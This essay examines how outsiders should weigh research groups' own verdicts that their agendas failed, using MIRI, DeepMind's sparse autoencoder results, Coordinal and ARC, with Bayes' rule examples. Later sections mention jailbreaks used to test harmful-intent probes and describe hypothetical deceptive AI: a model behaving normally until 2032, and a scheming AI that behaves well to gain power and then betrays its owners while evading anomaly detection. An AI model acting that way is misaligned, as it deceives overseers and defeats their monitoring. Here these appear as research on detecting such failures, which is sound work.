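# Biases in self-assessed research failure and how outsiders should update on them

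## What an outsider faces when a research group says its agenda failed

In December 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, told its supporters that its main research push of the past three years had "largely failed". The research sought new technical foundations for advanced AI that didn't rely on today's machine-learning methods, so that people could understand a system's reasoning and direct it. In *2020 updates and strategy*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope left in this research to keep their main efforts there. Soares did not know whether the fault lay with the team, the difficulty of the field or the underlying theory. Everyone working on similar ideas or funding them now had to decide what MIRI's announcement meant for their own plans.

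MIRI's field is AI alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and officials discussed, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. It adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. MIRI's programme departed from that emphasis because it concerned how a system thinks as well as what it does.

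A research agenda is a connected programme of problems and methods that a group pursues over years towards a stated goal. In practice, the boundaries between agendas are loose. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, sorts the work into about 70 agendas, and its *Methodology* page says that similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" may hold an agenda together. So when a group gives up on its agenda, it may be unclear who else was pursuing the same one.

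The survey also keeps a "Graveyard" of inactive agendas, but an agenda can end up there without anyone declaring it a failure, because people change jobs or lose interest. By contrast, a verdict is a group's public statement that its own agenda, or a main part of it, has failed or is no longer worth its main effort. MIRI's announcement was one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave another in a 2025 paper that Arb Research lists, where it reported negative results for sparse autoencoders (a tool for breaking a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret) and made them a lower priority.

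The people who know most about an agenda are the ones who spent years on it. They know which ideas they tried and dropped, how fast the work was going, and whether the obstacles looked like bad luck or fundamental limits. Much of this is private information, meaning what a group learned by doing the work and has not published, including its failed attempts and practical judgment. MIRI had kept most of the 2017 programme secret by default, so an unusually large share of its information was private. But the people who did the work also have the most at stake in whether it is judged a failure, including their salaries, their reputations and years of their lives. An outsider who accepts their verdict outright also accepts any bias in it, but ignoring the verdict would mean discarding the best evidence available.

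### Who the outsiders are

An outsider is anyone outside a research group who must decide what the group's verdict means for their own beliefs, work or money. The four kinds of outsider that matter most face different decisions.

A researcher pursuing a similar approach has to decide whether to continue. Unlike most outsiders, they can compare the group's verdict with their own results. But in 2020, a researcher who was also trying to build AI on more transparent foundations had no good way to tell whether MIRI had already tried the same method, because MIRI had not published its attempts.

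For a researcher on a different approach, MIRI's verdict is mainly some evidence about how hard the whole alignment problem is. It is poor evidence that the researcher's own approach will work, since every approach might fail. MIRI's leaders also took care to discourage that inference by saying that they remained pessimistic about most other proposals and did not expect their next directions to resemble the popular ones. The researcher may still benefit in practice, because some of MIRI's staff were leaving for other work.

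Funders have to judge the team as well as its ideas. In April 2020 MIRI (2020) announced the largest grant in its history, $7,703,750 over two years from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Together with the remainder of an earlier grant, this came to about 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. Eight months after the announcement, the main programme had failed and roughly half the grant period was still to run. A funder in that position may think that a team that can recognise and admit a dead end is a good bet for the next project, or that the team managed the last one badly, and the verdict alone is not enough to decide between these views.

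A would-be donor pressed this point about five years later in the comments under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, asking which of MIRI's failures had been justifiable given what it knew at the time, and what its past projects showed about the team's competence for future ones. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, replied that a research push of 2020 and 2021 (possibly the same programme, though the dates do not quite match) had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. The employee had no analogies to help an outsider evaluate future projects, because MIRI meant to try things unlike anything it had done before. The answer is candid, but it gives a donor little basis for a decision except trust in the people involved.

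A newcomer, perhaps a student choosing a first project, has no past work to defend and very little evidence. Arb Research wrote its survey partly to help new researchers navigate the options, but it spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. With so little to go on, a newcomer can easily give a well-known group's verdict more weight than everything else they have read, though they can at least change direction without losing much work.

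### What can bend a verdict

Five pressures can distort a group's judgment of its own agenda. Sunk costs, the money, time or reputation a group has already spent and cannot recover, make stopping feel like waste. Funding incentives discourage a group from announcing a failure that could lose it the next grant. People who thought the problem nearly hopeless from the start give up after fewer setbacks than others would. A change of leadership gives the decision to people who have no earlier choice of their own to defend. People who already have another project in mind want a fresh start, which makes the old programme look worse to them than it is.

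Sunk costs and funding incentives tend to delay a group's conclusion that its agenda has failed, while pessimism, new leaders and the wish for a fresh start tend to hasten it. There are exceptions. For instance, a group whose donors have lost interest in its agenda has a reason to drop it early if it hopes to attract new money.

The direction matters because groups stop before they are certain of failure. Each has a stopping threshold, an estimated chance of success below which it gives up, and these pressures can move the threshold or the estimate. Suppose one group announces failure when it sees a 20% chance of success, and another continues until it sees only 1%. Both would say their agenda had failed, but the second group's announcement would be much worse news for anyone pursuing the same approach.

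Some of these pressures are visible in MIRI's own documents. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon (2024), MIRI's new chief executive, explained its turn towards policy and public communication and said the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. His new role and his pessimism may both have influenced that judgment, but they don't make it wrong. A pessimist may be right about a hard problem, and an organisation may pick a new leader because its old strategy has run its course. Money seems to have been a weaker pressure when MIRI announced failure in 2020, because it had received strong support that year and chose not to hold its usual winter fundraiser.

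### Bayes' rule in odds form

An outsider can use Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine an earlier belief with new evidence, to decide how far a verdict should move their opinion. The rule is simplest with odds. Yudkowsky (2016) gives a medical example in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. Suppose a group of patients has one sick person for every four healthy ones. The odds that a given patient is sick are then 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. This is the prior, the probability someone gives to a claim before hearing the new evidence.

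Now the patient takes a test that comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy people. A positive result is three times as probable if the patient is sick as if the patient is healthy, and this figure of three is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

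The posterior odds, meaning the odds after seeing the evidence, are 3 × 1/4, or 3 to 4, which is a probability of about 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Out of 50 patients, 10 are sick, and 9 of those test positive. The other 40 are healthy, and 12 of those test positive. So 9 of the 21 patients who test positive are sick. A positive result more than doubles the probability of illness, from 20% to 43%, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

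In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

where P(E | H) means the probability of E if H is true. A ratio above one is evidence for the hypothesis and a ratio below one is evidence against it. At exactly one, as Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Bayesian Updating*, their course notes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, point out, the evidence makes no difference either way.

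When a research group announces that its agenda failed, a natural hypothesis is that the agenda is intractable, meaning that a competent team could not make useful progress on it with the time and resources available. To weigh the announcement as evidence, an outsider needs to compare the probability that this group would announce failure if the agenda were intractable with the probability that it would do so if the agenda were tractable. People tend to leave out the second probability. A group that abandons projects easily is likely to announce failure in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to one and the announcement is weak evidence, however sincere. A group with strong reasons to carry on is less likely to give up on a tractable agenda, so its verdict should usually count for more.

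The prior matters just as much. Two outsiders who agree that a verdict has a likelihood ratio of three can still react to it very differently. Suppose one began with odds of 1 to 4 that the agenda was intractable. Like the patient, that person goes from 20% to 43%. The other already thought poorly of the agenda and began with odds of 4 to 1, so the same verdict moves them to 12 to 1, or from 80% to 92%.

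### Changing a belief and changing what one does

A decision depends on the stakes as well as the posterior probability. Orloff and Bloom show this with Marfan syndrome, an inherited disease of connective tissue that affects about 1 person in 15,000. In their illustrative figures, 70% of people with the syndrome have at least one of certain eye problems, compared with 7% of people without it, so finding such a problem has a likelihood ratio of 10. A second sign, being able to wrap a hand around the other wrist so that the thumb covers the little fingernail, has a likelihood ratio of 9. A person with both signs has odds about 90 times higher than before, but the probability of the syndrome is still only about 0.6%. The person almost certainly does not have it, but further tests may still be worthwhile because the complications can be fatal.

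A funder can doubt that a research agenda will succeed and still support it, if success would be worth a great deal or few others are trying. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* records that Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for MIRI in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its agenda. Open Philanthropy was unconvinced that MIRI's approach was valuable relative to other directions, and it had trouble evaluating the technical quality of the work. It still saw enough value in MIRI to support it, but kept the grant modest because of these doubts.

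MIRI's 2020 verdict was partly a report of a decision. Soares explained that the work was going too slowly given how soon he and his colleagues expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. He argued that it was therefore better to give up and look for something with a real chance. He and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory. An outsider who expected the technology to take much longer could have accepted everything MIRI said about its results and still carried on with similar work. Even people inside MIRI, who had access to far more of the evidence than any outsider, made different choices. Some left, some tried to rescue the programme and some turned to other experiments.

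A newcomer who is almost evenly torn between two agendas may choose one because of a weak verdict against the other, even though that verdict hardly changes what the newcomer believes about either.

An outsider first has to establish what the group is claiming, because Bayes' rule needs a definite hypothesis, and "our agenda failed" might mean that the theory is wrong or only that one team was too slow. The outsider should then examine the evidence for the claim, including how much of it anyone outside the group can check. The third step is to consider the pressures on the group toward or away from declaring failure, since they affect how probable the announcement would have been if the agenda were tractable. Only then can the outsider calculate much. If several groups have given up on similar work, the outsider must also check that their verdicts are independent. Orloff and Bloom could multiply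 10 by 9 only because they assumed that the two signs occur independently, both among people with the syndrome and among people without it, whereas research groups read one another's announcements and may be repeating a single judgment. The decision comes last, and a funder and a newcomer who reach the same probability may reasonably do different things.

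## Reading what the announcement says has failed

"Our agenda failed" can mean at least five things. The list below starts with the claim that would tell an outsider the least about whether anyone else could succeed, and each later claim would tell them more.

| Claim | Evidence it would need | Outsiders it concerns most |
|---|---|---|
| We are stopping. | The group's word, and a look at where its staff and money have gone | Funders, and anyone hoping to join the group or work with it |
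| This project produced too little. | A list of results, set against goals the group wrote down beforehand | Funders considering the group's next grant |
| Our execution was poor. | Records of what the group planned and what it did, or a better-run attempt that got further | Funders, and researchers who could run the same project differently |
| The underlying theory is flawed. | A proof, a counterexample, or a well-run experiment that contradicts the theory | Researchers who rely on the same theory, and newcomers about to join them |
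| The problem is intractable. | Failures by competent teams using unlike approaches, or an argument that covers every approach | Everyone working on the problem |

Evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for the next. Poor execution counts in favour of the theory, in a sense, because it means the team did not test the theory properly. A flawed theory can ruin one research agenda, but other agendas might still solve the problem.

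Evidence from medicine suggests that knowing only that a study stopped reveals little about why. People who halt a clinical trial early can enter their reason in the American register ClinicalTrials.gov. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, trained a language model on reasons that people had sorted by hand, then used it to sort 28,561 stopped trials. About 37% had stopped because too few patients enrolled. Only 7.6% had stopped because the treatment did not seem to work or the trial looked futile, and 3.4% had stopped over safety. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) examined 367 terminated trials in Germany and California and found that a larger share, though still only 22%, had ended for scientific reasons. Four of those trials ended because there was evidence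 that the treatment was working.

These figures exclude trials that ran to their planned end. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite an estimate that poor efficacy or safety explains 79% of all clinical failures. A research agenda seldom has a planned end, so an outsider has to ask whether the group ever tested its central idea.

The stated reason may also be incomplete. Trials that stopped for lack of patients had weaker genetic evidence behind their treatments, which the researchers had not expected. Trials that stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic showed no such pattern. The researchers suspect that some people who halted trials had lost confidence in the treatment, whatever reason they gave.

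Telling poor execution apart from a flawed theory requires records of how the work was done. *Theory-Driven Process Evaluation of the SHINE Trial* (Mbuya, Jones and colleagues, 2015) calls the two "program failure" and "theory failure". In the trial, village health workers in rural Zimbabwe taught families about hygiene and infant feeding to try to improve children's growth. The researchers planned to measure every step in between: what the health workers knew, what they delivered, what mothers learned and what households then did. If the children grew no better, these records could show where the process had broken down.

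Mbuya and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in four countries that compared meat with fortified cereal for young children and found no difference in growth. Records showed that staff had followed the plan closely, so the researchers could be more confident that poor delivery did not explain the result. Before accepting that a research group's theory was at fault, an outsider would want similar evidence that the group had carried out its plan.

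### What MIRI set out to do in 2017

Since 2014 MIRI had pursued a mostly mathematical agenda called Agent Foundations. It concerns how to describe good reasoning and decision-making for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. In 2017 MIRI began a second line of work alongside it, and Soares later said this second line had largely failed.

Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described three themes in MIRI's research. One was a search for new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to reduce error. MIRI wanted the new methods to apply as broadly as gradient descent but be much easier to understand and direct. Another theme was finding parts of cognition that people could make transparent. The third was running experiments on alignment problems deeper than any yet put into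 software. MIRI's staff wrote programs, many in Haskell, a language built around mathematical functions, to test their intuitions.

All of this work aimed at what MIRI calls "deconfusion", getting to the point where one can think about a topic without constantly lapsing into nonsense. Failure to reach that goal is hard to recognise, even for the researchers themselves. Soares did not expect the new algorithms to sort pictures of cats any time soon. He said the evidence of progress was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. MIRI kept the technical details private. But he was confident. Nobody on the team expected the research to die soon, and some hoped it would eventually open a way into every basic alignment problem.

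MIRI's first progress report on the new work, *2018 in Review* (2019), describes progress as "steady and significant" but much slower than MIRI wanted, partly because of the usual difficulties of software development. The review also gives numerical scores for Agent Foundations. Scott Garrabrant, who led that research, had predicted "modest" progress on decision theory, a 3 on his scale, and gave the published results a 2. On another topic he had predicted a 3 and gave a 1. MIRI cautioned that these scores covered only published work and were a poor guide to its overall progress. The 2017 research had no scores, so outsiders could measure "too little" only against the hopes its leaders had stated.

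They said more about those hopes in a December 2019 appeal to donors (MIRI, 2019). Soares reported "steady progress", meaning that he felt less confused each week. For instance, he and his colleagues might realise that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. But he was disappointed by how much time had gone into sorting out his own ideas, and he had expected exciting results sooner. He still predicted such results "before too long", and MIRI planned to hire about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

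A year later he had given up on the project as his main work. The two reports can be reconciled, because the steady progress was in understanding and the disappointment was about results. MIRI reported no proof or experiment in the meantime that had gone against the theory. In 2020, outsiders mainly learned that Soares's forecast had been wrong. This is some evidence against the agenda, since a sound one would have been more likely to produce results by then. It is also evidence that the agenda's leaders had misjudged how long such work takes.

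### What Soares meant by "largely failed"

In a December 2020 statement (MIRI, 2020), Soares explained that the project had largely failed "in the sense that neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope in it" to keep their main efforts there. This definition is about two people's hopes and where they would put their time. Together with his complaint about slow progress, it supports the two weakest claims in the table, that the leaders were stopping and that the project had produced too little.

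Soares did not commit to any of the stronger claims. He left open whether the team, the domain or the theory was at fault, so outsiders have to judge that for themselves. The phrase "the inherent difficulty of the domain" could mean that alignment is too hard for anyone, or only that it is too hard to build AI on foundations other than gradient descent. The second reading would give researchers who work on ordinary neural networks little reason to worry.

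Slow progress counted as failure partly because Soares was working to a deadline, the arrival of artificial general intelligence. As early as 2018 he wrote that haste was essential, although he also reported significant disagreement inside MIRI about how much time was left. The verdict therefore depends on a guess about when artificial general intelligence will arrive as well as on a judgment of the research.

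Soares and others at MIRI who still had some hope for the theory thought they might rescue the projects by finding and correcting mistakes in their own approach, which suggests they took poor execution seriously as an explanation. Some of the staff attempted this, even though it would take time away from finding better plans. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI was still supporting the 2017 research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, so even "we are stopping" is a little too strong. The leaders moved their main effort elsewhere, but they would have had little reason to continue the research at all if they had found a fatal flaw.

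The shorter versions left out much of this. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, a post of highlights on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes the definition of failure and then skips to the search for new plans, omitting the sentences in between about the possible causes and the deadline. Someone who read only the highlights would have learned that the project had largely failed, but not that Soares didn't know why. The 2024 update has almost the same shortened quotation.

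MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) is milder. It reports "less concrete progress than we expected" and says that MIRI was "scaling back" the work. This is consistent with the full statement, but a reader could easily take it to mean an ordinary change of priorities. A funder who saw the newsletter and a newcomer who saw the highlights might have formed quite different ideas of how badly things had gone, though both had read MIRI's own words.

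### The agenda MIRI had not given up

At least one reader thought the failure covered more than it did. The LessWrong question *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations* opens by saying that MIRI had apparently given up on its main approach, and asks for other people's best ideas. It originally said that MIRI was giving up on its approach to "agent foundations". A MIRI employee replied that MIRI was scaling back only the research it had begun in 2017, and that work on Agent Foundations continued.

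The confusion came partly from the name "agent foundations". The person had meant it broadly, to cover any attempt at a basic understanding of how agency works. MIRI used it for a particular set of problems, most of which it had set out in its 2014 agenda. The person added a note explaining this and changed the wording to "understanding agency".

The mistake was understandable. Soares had described the 2017 research as an attack on the same sort of problem from new angles, and had said that anyone unexcited by MIRI's earlier theories would probably be unexcited by the new work too. The failure of that work may therefore be weak evidence about Agent Foundations, but MIRI had not announced that conclusion, so an outsider who draws it has to defend it. One answer to the question argued that agent foundations had run into difficulties and should return to its philosophical roots. That may be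 good advice, but Soares's statement gives it little support, because he was unsure whether even the theory behind the 2017 research was flawed.

The full statement contained enough information to prevent the error. MIRI said in it that it had been running many other programmes in parallel, and described two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. One is Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which model agency without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The other is infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which models reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider.

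MIRI continued to house the Agent Foundations team until the end of June 2024. According to *MIRI updates*, the team then left to continue independently because Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that such work would yield significant results in time. A newcomer who ruled out the field in 2020 on MIRI's authority would have done so more than three years before MIRI stopped supporting it.

### When an organisation closes but its idea may survive

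Coordinal Research, a small startup that set out to automate AI safety research, wound down in 2026. A researcher would ask its system to repeat a published experiment with some change, and the system would write the code, run the experiment and return a report. The founder's account of the closure is mostly about the organisation. Two partnerships with cofounders ended, and fundraising never stopped, because an early investment of $125,000 was too little to pay two salaries for long. The founder was also trying to do three jobs at once, kept adding features and showed the product to almost nobody. A friend who finally tried it couldn't work out how to use it.

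None of this implies that AI cannot automate safety research. In its last months, Coordinal's system roughly tripled its average score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. This is only modest evidence that AI can automate safety research, because the tasks test general research engineering and newer AI models soon matched or beat the results. The founder still expected AI to speed up research, and thought it would be good for safety work to benefit first.

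One of the founder's complaints applies beyond Coordinal: AI companies tend to build this kind of tool anyway, and faster than a small outside group can. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, made an early version of Coordinal's system redundant. If the founder is right, building such tools from outside is a poor plan even for a well-run team, although the technology works. This matters to a funder considering a similar startup, but much less to a researcher who only wants to use automated tools.

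The founder also admitted to growing doubts about the original plan for doing good, which complicates the case. But the account is still much more specific than MIRI's about what went wrong. It concerns one organisation's execution and position, and contains hardly anything against the idea of automated research. Someone who classed both announcements as "failed alignment projects" would miss that difference.

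### Questions to put to an announcement

- Which work is the group stopping, and which is it continuing? Asking this keeps an outsider from writing off a neighbouring agenda with a similar name.
- Is the group abandoning the work or cutting it back? A reader who doesn't check may mistake a change of priorities for a discovery that the idea is hopeless.
- What had the group expected to produce by now? Without an answer, it is easy to confuse a project that missed very high hopes with one that achieved nothing.
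- Did the group carry out its plan well enough to test the theory? If not, an outsider who blames the theory is blaming something that nobody has properly tried.
- What causes does the full statement give, and how sure is the group of them? A summary may leave out the doubts, and its readers then become more certain than the people who did the work.
- Would the group still call this a failure if it had more time or money? Someone who skips this question may adopt the group's deadline or budget along with its opinion of the research.
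- Has anyone tried a substantially different approach to the same problem? One team's failure with one method is a poor reason to call the whole problem intractable.

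## Checking what the group knows and how much of it can be seen

After working out what a group is claiming, an outsider still has to ask what the group knows that supports the claim. Some of the evidence may be public. The rest is private and falls into four main kinds: unpublished failed attempts, a practical feel for the method, knowledge of the team's own effort and skill, and knowledge of how other people in the field got their results. These kinds differ in how much they reveal about the research direction, as opposed to the people who pursued it, and in how easily an outsider can obtain them.

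### Four kinds of private information

Unpublished failures are often the best evidence about a direction, but their weight depends on how much the attempts differed. Suppose a serious attempt has a 20% chance of working if the agenda is tractable and a 1% chance if it is intractable. A single failure then favours intractability by a likelihood ratio of only 0.99/0.80, or about 1.2. Ten independent failures have a ratio of about 8. If the ten attempts were variations on one idea and shared one flaw, they provide little more evidence than a single failure. An outsider can ask the group for a list of what it tried, with a line on why it gave up each attempt. Most groups could write such a list even if they wanted to keep the details private.

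People who have used a method for years also develop a feel for it. They can often tell whether a bad result calls for more tuning or has a deeper cause, even when they can't explain how they know. This feel is directly relevant to judging the research direction, although it may apply only to one version of the method. An outsider can acquire some of it by using the method for a few weeks or by working beside the people who use it, though few outsiders get the chance to work with them. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), for instance, describes a two-week visit to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley known for unusually abstract work, by someone who had long been curious about it.

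A group also knows how many people actually worked on the problem, for how long, and how skilled they were. This is mostly information about the team, and it bears on the research direction only by affecting how much each failure should count. A failure after three months of part-time work by beginners is weak evidence against any direction. Groups may not judge their own skill very well, but outsiders can learn a fair amount about the effort from budgets, former employees and staff pages. ARC, for example, lists five full-time researchers, one of whom is also its executive director, so if it gave up, that would be the failure of a very small team.

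Finally, insiders hear how other people in their field got their results. They may know that a celebrated success took dozens of tries, or that it worked only on the example in the paper. This can matter more for judging the research direction than the group's own failures, because it draws on several teams' work. It is also the easiest of the four for outsiders to check without the group's help. They can rerun published experiments, compare the method with the simplest alternative, or talk to people who have tried to use it and have no stake in its reputation.

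### The evidence DeepMind showed

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an unusual amount of what it knew. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why they were turning away from sparse autoencoders, a method that they and much of their field had put a lot of work into.

When a language model reads a prompt, each layer of the network represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. The activations hold a great deal of information about the text, but a single number in the list seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the list in terms of a much larger set of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. In a typical design it turns the activations x into latents f, and then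 tries to rebuild the activations from the latents:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here σ is a function that sets most latents to zero, and training adjusts the W's and b's. The training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a penalty for active latents)

so the autoencoder has to rebuild x accurately while using few latents. The constant λ sets the balance between the two aims. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. The hope was that each latent would turn out to match one concept the model really uses, such as violence or a question mark.

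A linear probe is a cruder tool. Researchers collect prompts with and without some property, record the activations, and fit one weight to each number in the activation vector so that the weighted sum w·x + b is high when the property is present. The probe can recognise the property, but it doesn't break the activations down into concepts.

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an autoencoder against, so the team looked for a practical task on which a good autoencoder should beat simpler methods, or at least come close. It chose detecting harmful intent, which means the user is asking for help with something harmful. The team expected a probe limited to a few latents to rely on the concepts that matter, and so to keep working on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe has more freedom to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

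The experiments used Gemma 2 9B, a language model whose weights Google has released. The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another, and kept 1,014 more for validation. It then tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which differed systematically from the training set. To make the task harder, the team attached jailbreaks, wordings designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request. It also attached instructions that made a harmful-looking request innocent, such as asking only how many words the request contained. The team used some of these additions in training and saved others for the test.

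Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single latent did worse. Probes that used five or more latents closed most of the gap, but they lost accuracy on the unfamiliar prompts while the linear probe hardly did, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

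The team checked whether its comparison was unfair because the original autoencoders had been trained on ordinary text instead of the model's own conversations. Further training on conversations improved them, but they did not catch up. The team also fitted linear probes to the rebuilt activations x̂. On unfamiliar prompts, these scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than probes on the real activations x, so the autoencoders were losing some useful information.

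The autoencoders helped improve the linear probe's score, which favoured the probe in the comparison. While preparing the data, the team noticed an autoencoder latent that responded to question marks and separated the two classes very well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team fixed this flaw and others like it, although it thought it might have found them some other way.

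A sceptical outsider could repeat most of this test, because Google released both the model and the original autoencoders, although part of the test set came from an internal collection. The team called the probing results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own", and its decision also drew on other evidence. Other groups had reported negative results for autoencoders on further kinds of probing, on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and on steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that linear probes were better at detecting deception. The few clear successes mostly involved narrow tasks, such as recognising regular expressions (search patterns used in programming). Among other known defects, the autoencoders missed some concepts, and their latents often failed to respond when they should.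 The team argued that if autoencoders were really a big advance, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them.

That last argument is persuasive only if people had looked hard for good uses, and in the right places. Outsiders can rerun the probes, but they again have to rely on private information about the team's search for a suitable task and its reading of what colleagues elsewhere had tried.

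The team still liked sparse autoencoders for exploring puzzling behaviour in models, and it thought research on their limitations was worthwhile. It was not giving up on them for good, and it explicitly did not claim that they were useless or that no one should work on them. It also admitted that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that somebody will fix. By December 2025 the team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering more generally, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

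### What the DeepMind test was evidence against

Because the team published its evidence, people outside the team could question its reasoning. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the team had drawn a conclusion about the wrong thing. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. In Marks's view, the experiment tested a broader idea, that a classifier is more reliable when it depends on a few sensible concepts. If that idea failed, it counted against interpretability as a whole, in a setting where Marks had seen no strong reason to expect interpretability to help.

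Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, replied that the probing test was only one reason he changed his mind. Other failed applications, the defects in the autoencoders and the contrived nature of the successes had also influenced him. He conceded that the test was the more emotionally salient factor, and that his team disagreed about how much it should count. But he still held the result against autoencoders, because people justified them by their usefulness, detecting harmful intent is useful, and a simpler method did it better. He would have been content if autoencoders had lost narrowly, but the size of the gap suggested to him that they had not found the right concepts.

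Marks accepted many of these reasons but asked what each was evidence against. Poor reconstruction of the activations is a fault of autoencoders in particular. But when a method that involves no understanding of the network does a job better, that usually means the job didn't need interpretability. Marks counted linear probes among such methods when researchers use them only to classify. Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the post, mostly agreed and said he had become less hopeful about interpretability in general.

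Each of them has a point. The model contained the information that the autoencoder's reconstruction lost, so that result does count against autoencoders, as Nanda thought. The sparse probes' trouble with unfamiliar prompts is more ambiguous, and the team wrote that it had become less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should win such a test. A newcomer who abandons autoencoders because of the probing test may move to another interpretability method that would have failed it too.

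The exchange also helps explain why people who accept the same results can change their minds by different amounts. Marks came to agree that many researchers had valued autoencoders as a step towards a complete and accurate inventory of what a model is doing, and that these researchers had a lot to rethink. He had only ever hoped for a rough tool, so he had less to rethink. Nanda described the initial hopes for the method as very ambitious. Outsiders who never shared those hopes should not be as disappointed as DeepMind was, even if they accept every number in its report.

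### ARC's attempt to explain neural networks

ARC's case is useful because people who worked on its agenda together, and saw much of the same unpublished material, disagree about whether it can succeed. ARC has not declared the agenda a failure.

The agenda starts from a limit on ordinary testing. Suppose testers can run a model only 10,000 times. A catastrophic error that occurs once in 100,000 runs has about a 90% chance of never appearing, and if it doesn't appear, the testers can't distinguish it from an error that occurs once in a trillion runs. Some errors may also be rare in tests but common later. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC wants to estimate the probability of such behaviour by analysing the calculations inside the network. For this it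 needs what it calls mechanistic explanations, which would be mathematical objects that a computer could find and use but people could not read.

ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but the basic rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, illustrated the rule with whole numbers. Each number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value of all the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Someone who samples 1,000 and finds 520 even and 480 odd would estimate 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate begins with an argument that the two cases should be about equally common and that knowing one number's value doesn't help predict another's. The sample then provides no information about the remaining numbers, so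 the estimate is 40/2³⁰, which is practically zero. This estimate could be badly wrong if the argument is mistaken, but it can't be skewed in the same way by the few cases one has examined, which are exactly the cases where a deceptive AI would try to look good.

### Matolcsi's objections and the reply from ARC

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in the agenda. In spring 2025 he published three posts about its obstacles.

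Matolcsi worried most about facts that a model has simply learned from the world. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the network contains no deeper reason. ARC's method would have to accept such a fact without further explanation, but it must not do the same with "this model behaves well whenever we ask it to", because that could also be true of a deceptive model. He saw no principled way to separate the two cases and felt that ARC kept putting the question off.

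Matolcsi also doubted one of the main uses ARC had in mind, which he described in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). In a hypothetical case where an AI guards a diamond in a vault, ARC hoped to notice when the cameras show the diamond for an unusual reason, for example because the AI has stolen it and tampered with them. But the reason is also unusual when a robber tries an entirely new technique and the AI honestly defeats it, so Matolcsi expected frequent false alarms. He also suspected that a scheming AI that finally betrays its owners would be acting for its usual reason, since it had behaved well all along to gain power later.

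The other main use was estimating the probability of rare outputs, for which there was some experimental evidence. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested a method based on ARC's ideas on small language models with one to four layers. According to Matolcsi (2025), in *Low Probability Estimation*, it did worse than importance sampling, a standard technique that picks inputs likely to trigger the rare event and then corrects for having done so. Matolcsi liked the paper but counted it as a negative result for the agenda. He asked how anyone could hope to estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, would write at least 100 words and end with a death threat. His main worry was that nobody knew what the algorithms ARC needed would even look like.

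He put the chance that the ambitious plan would work at about zero. By his account, his former colleagues usually said 10% to 20%.

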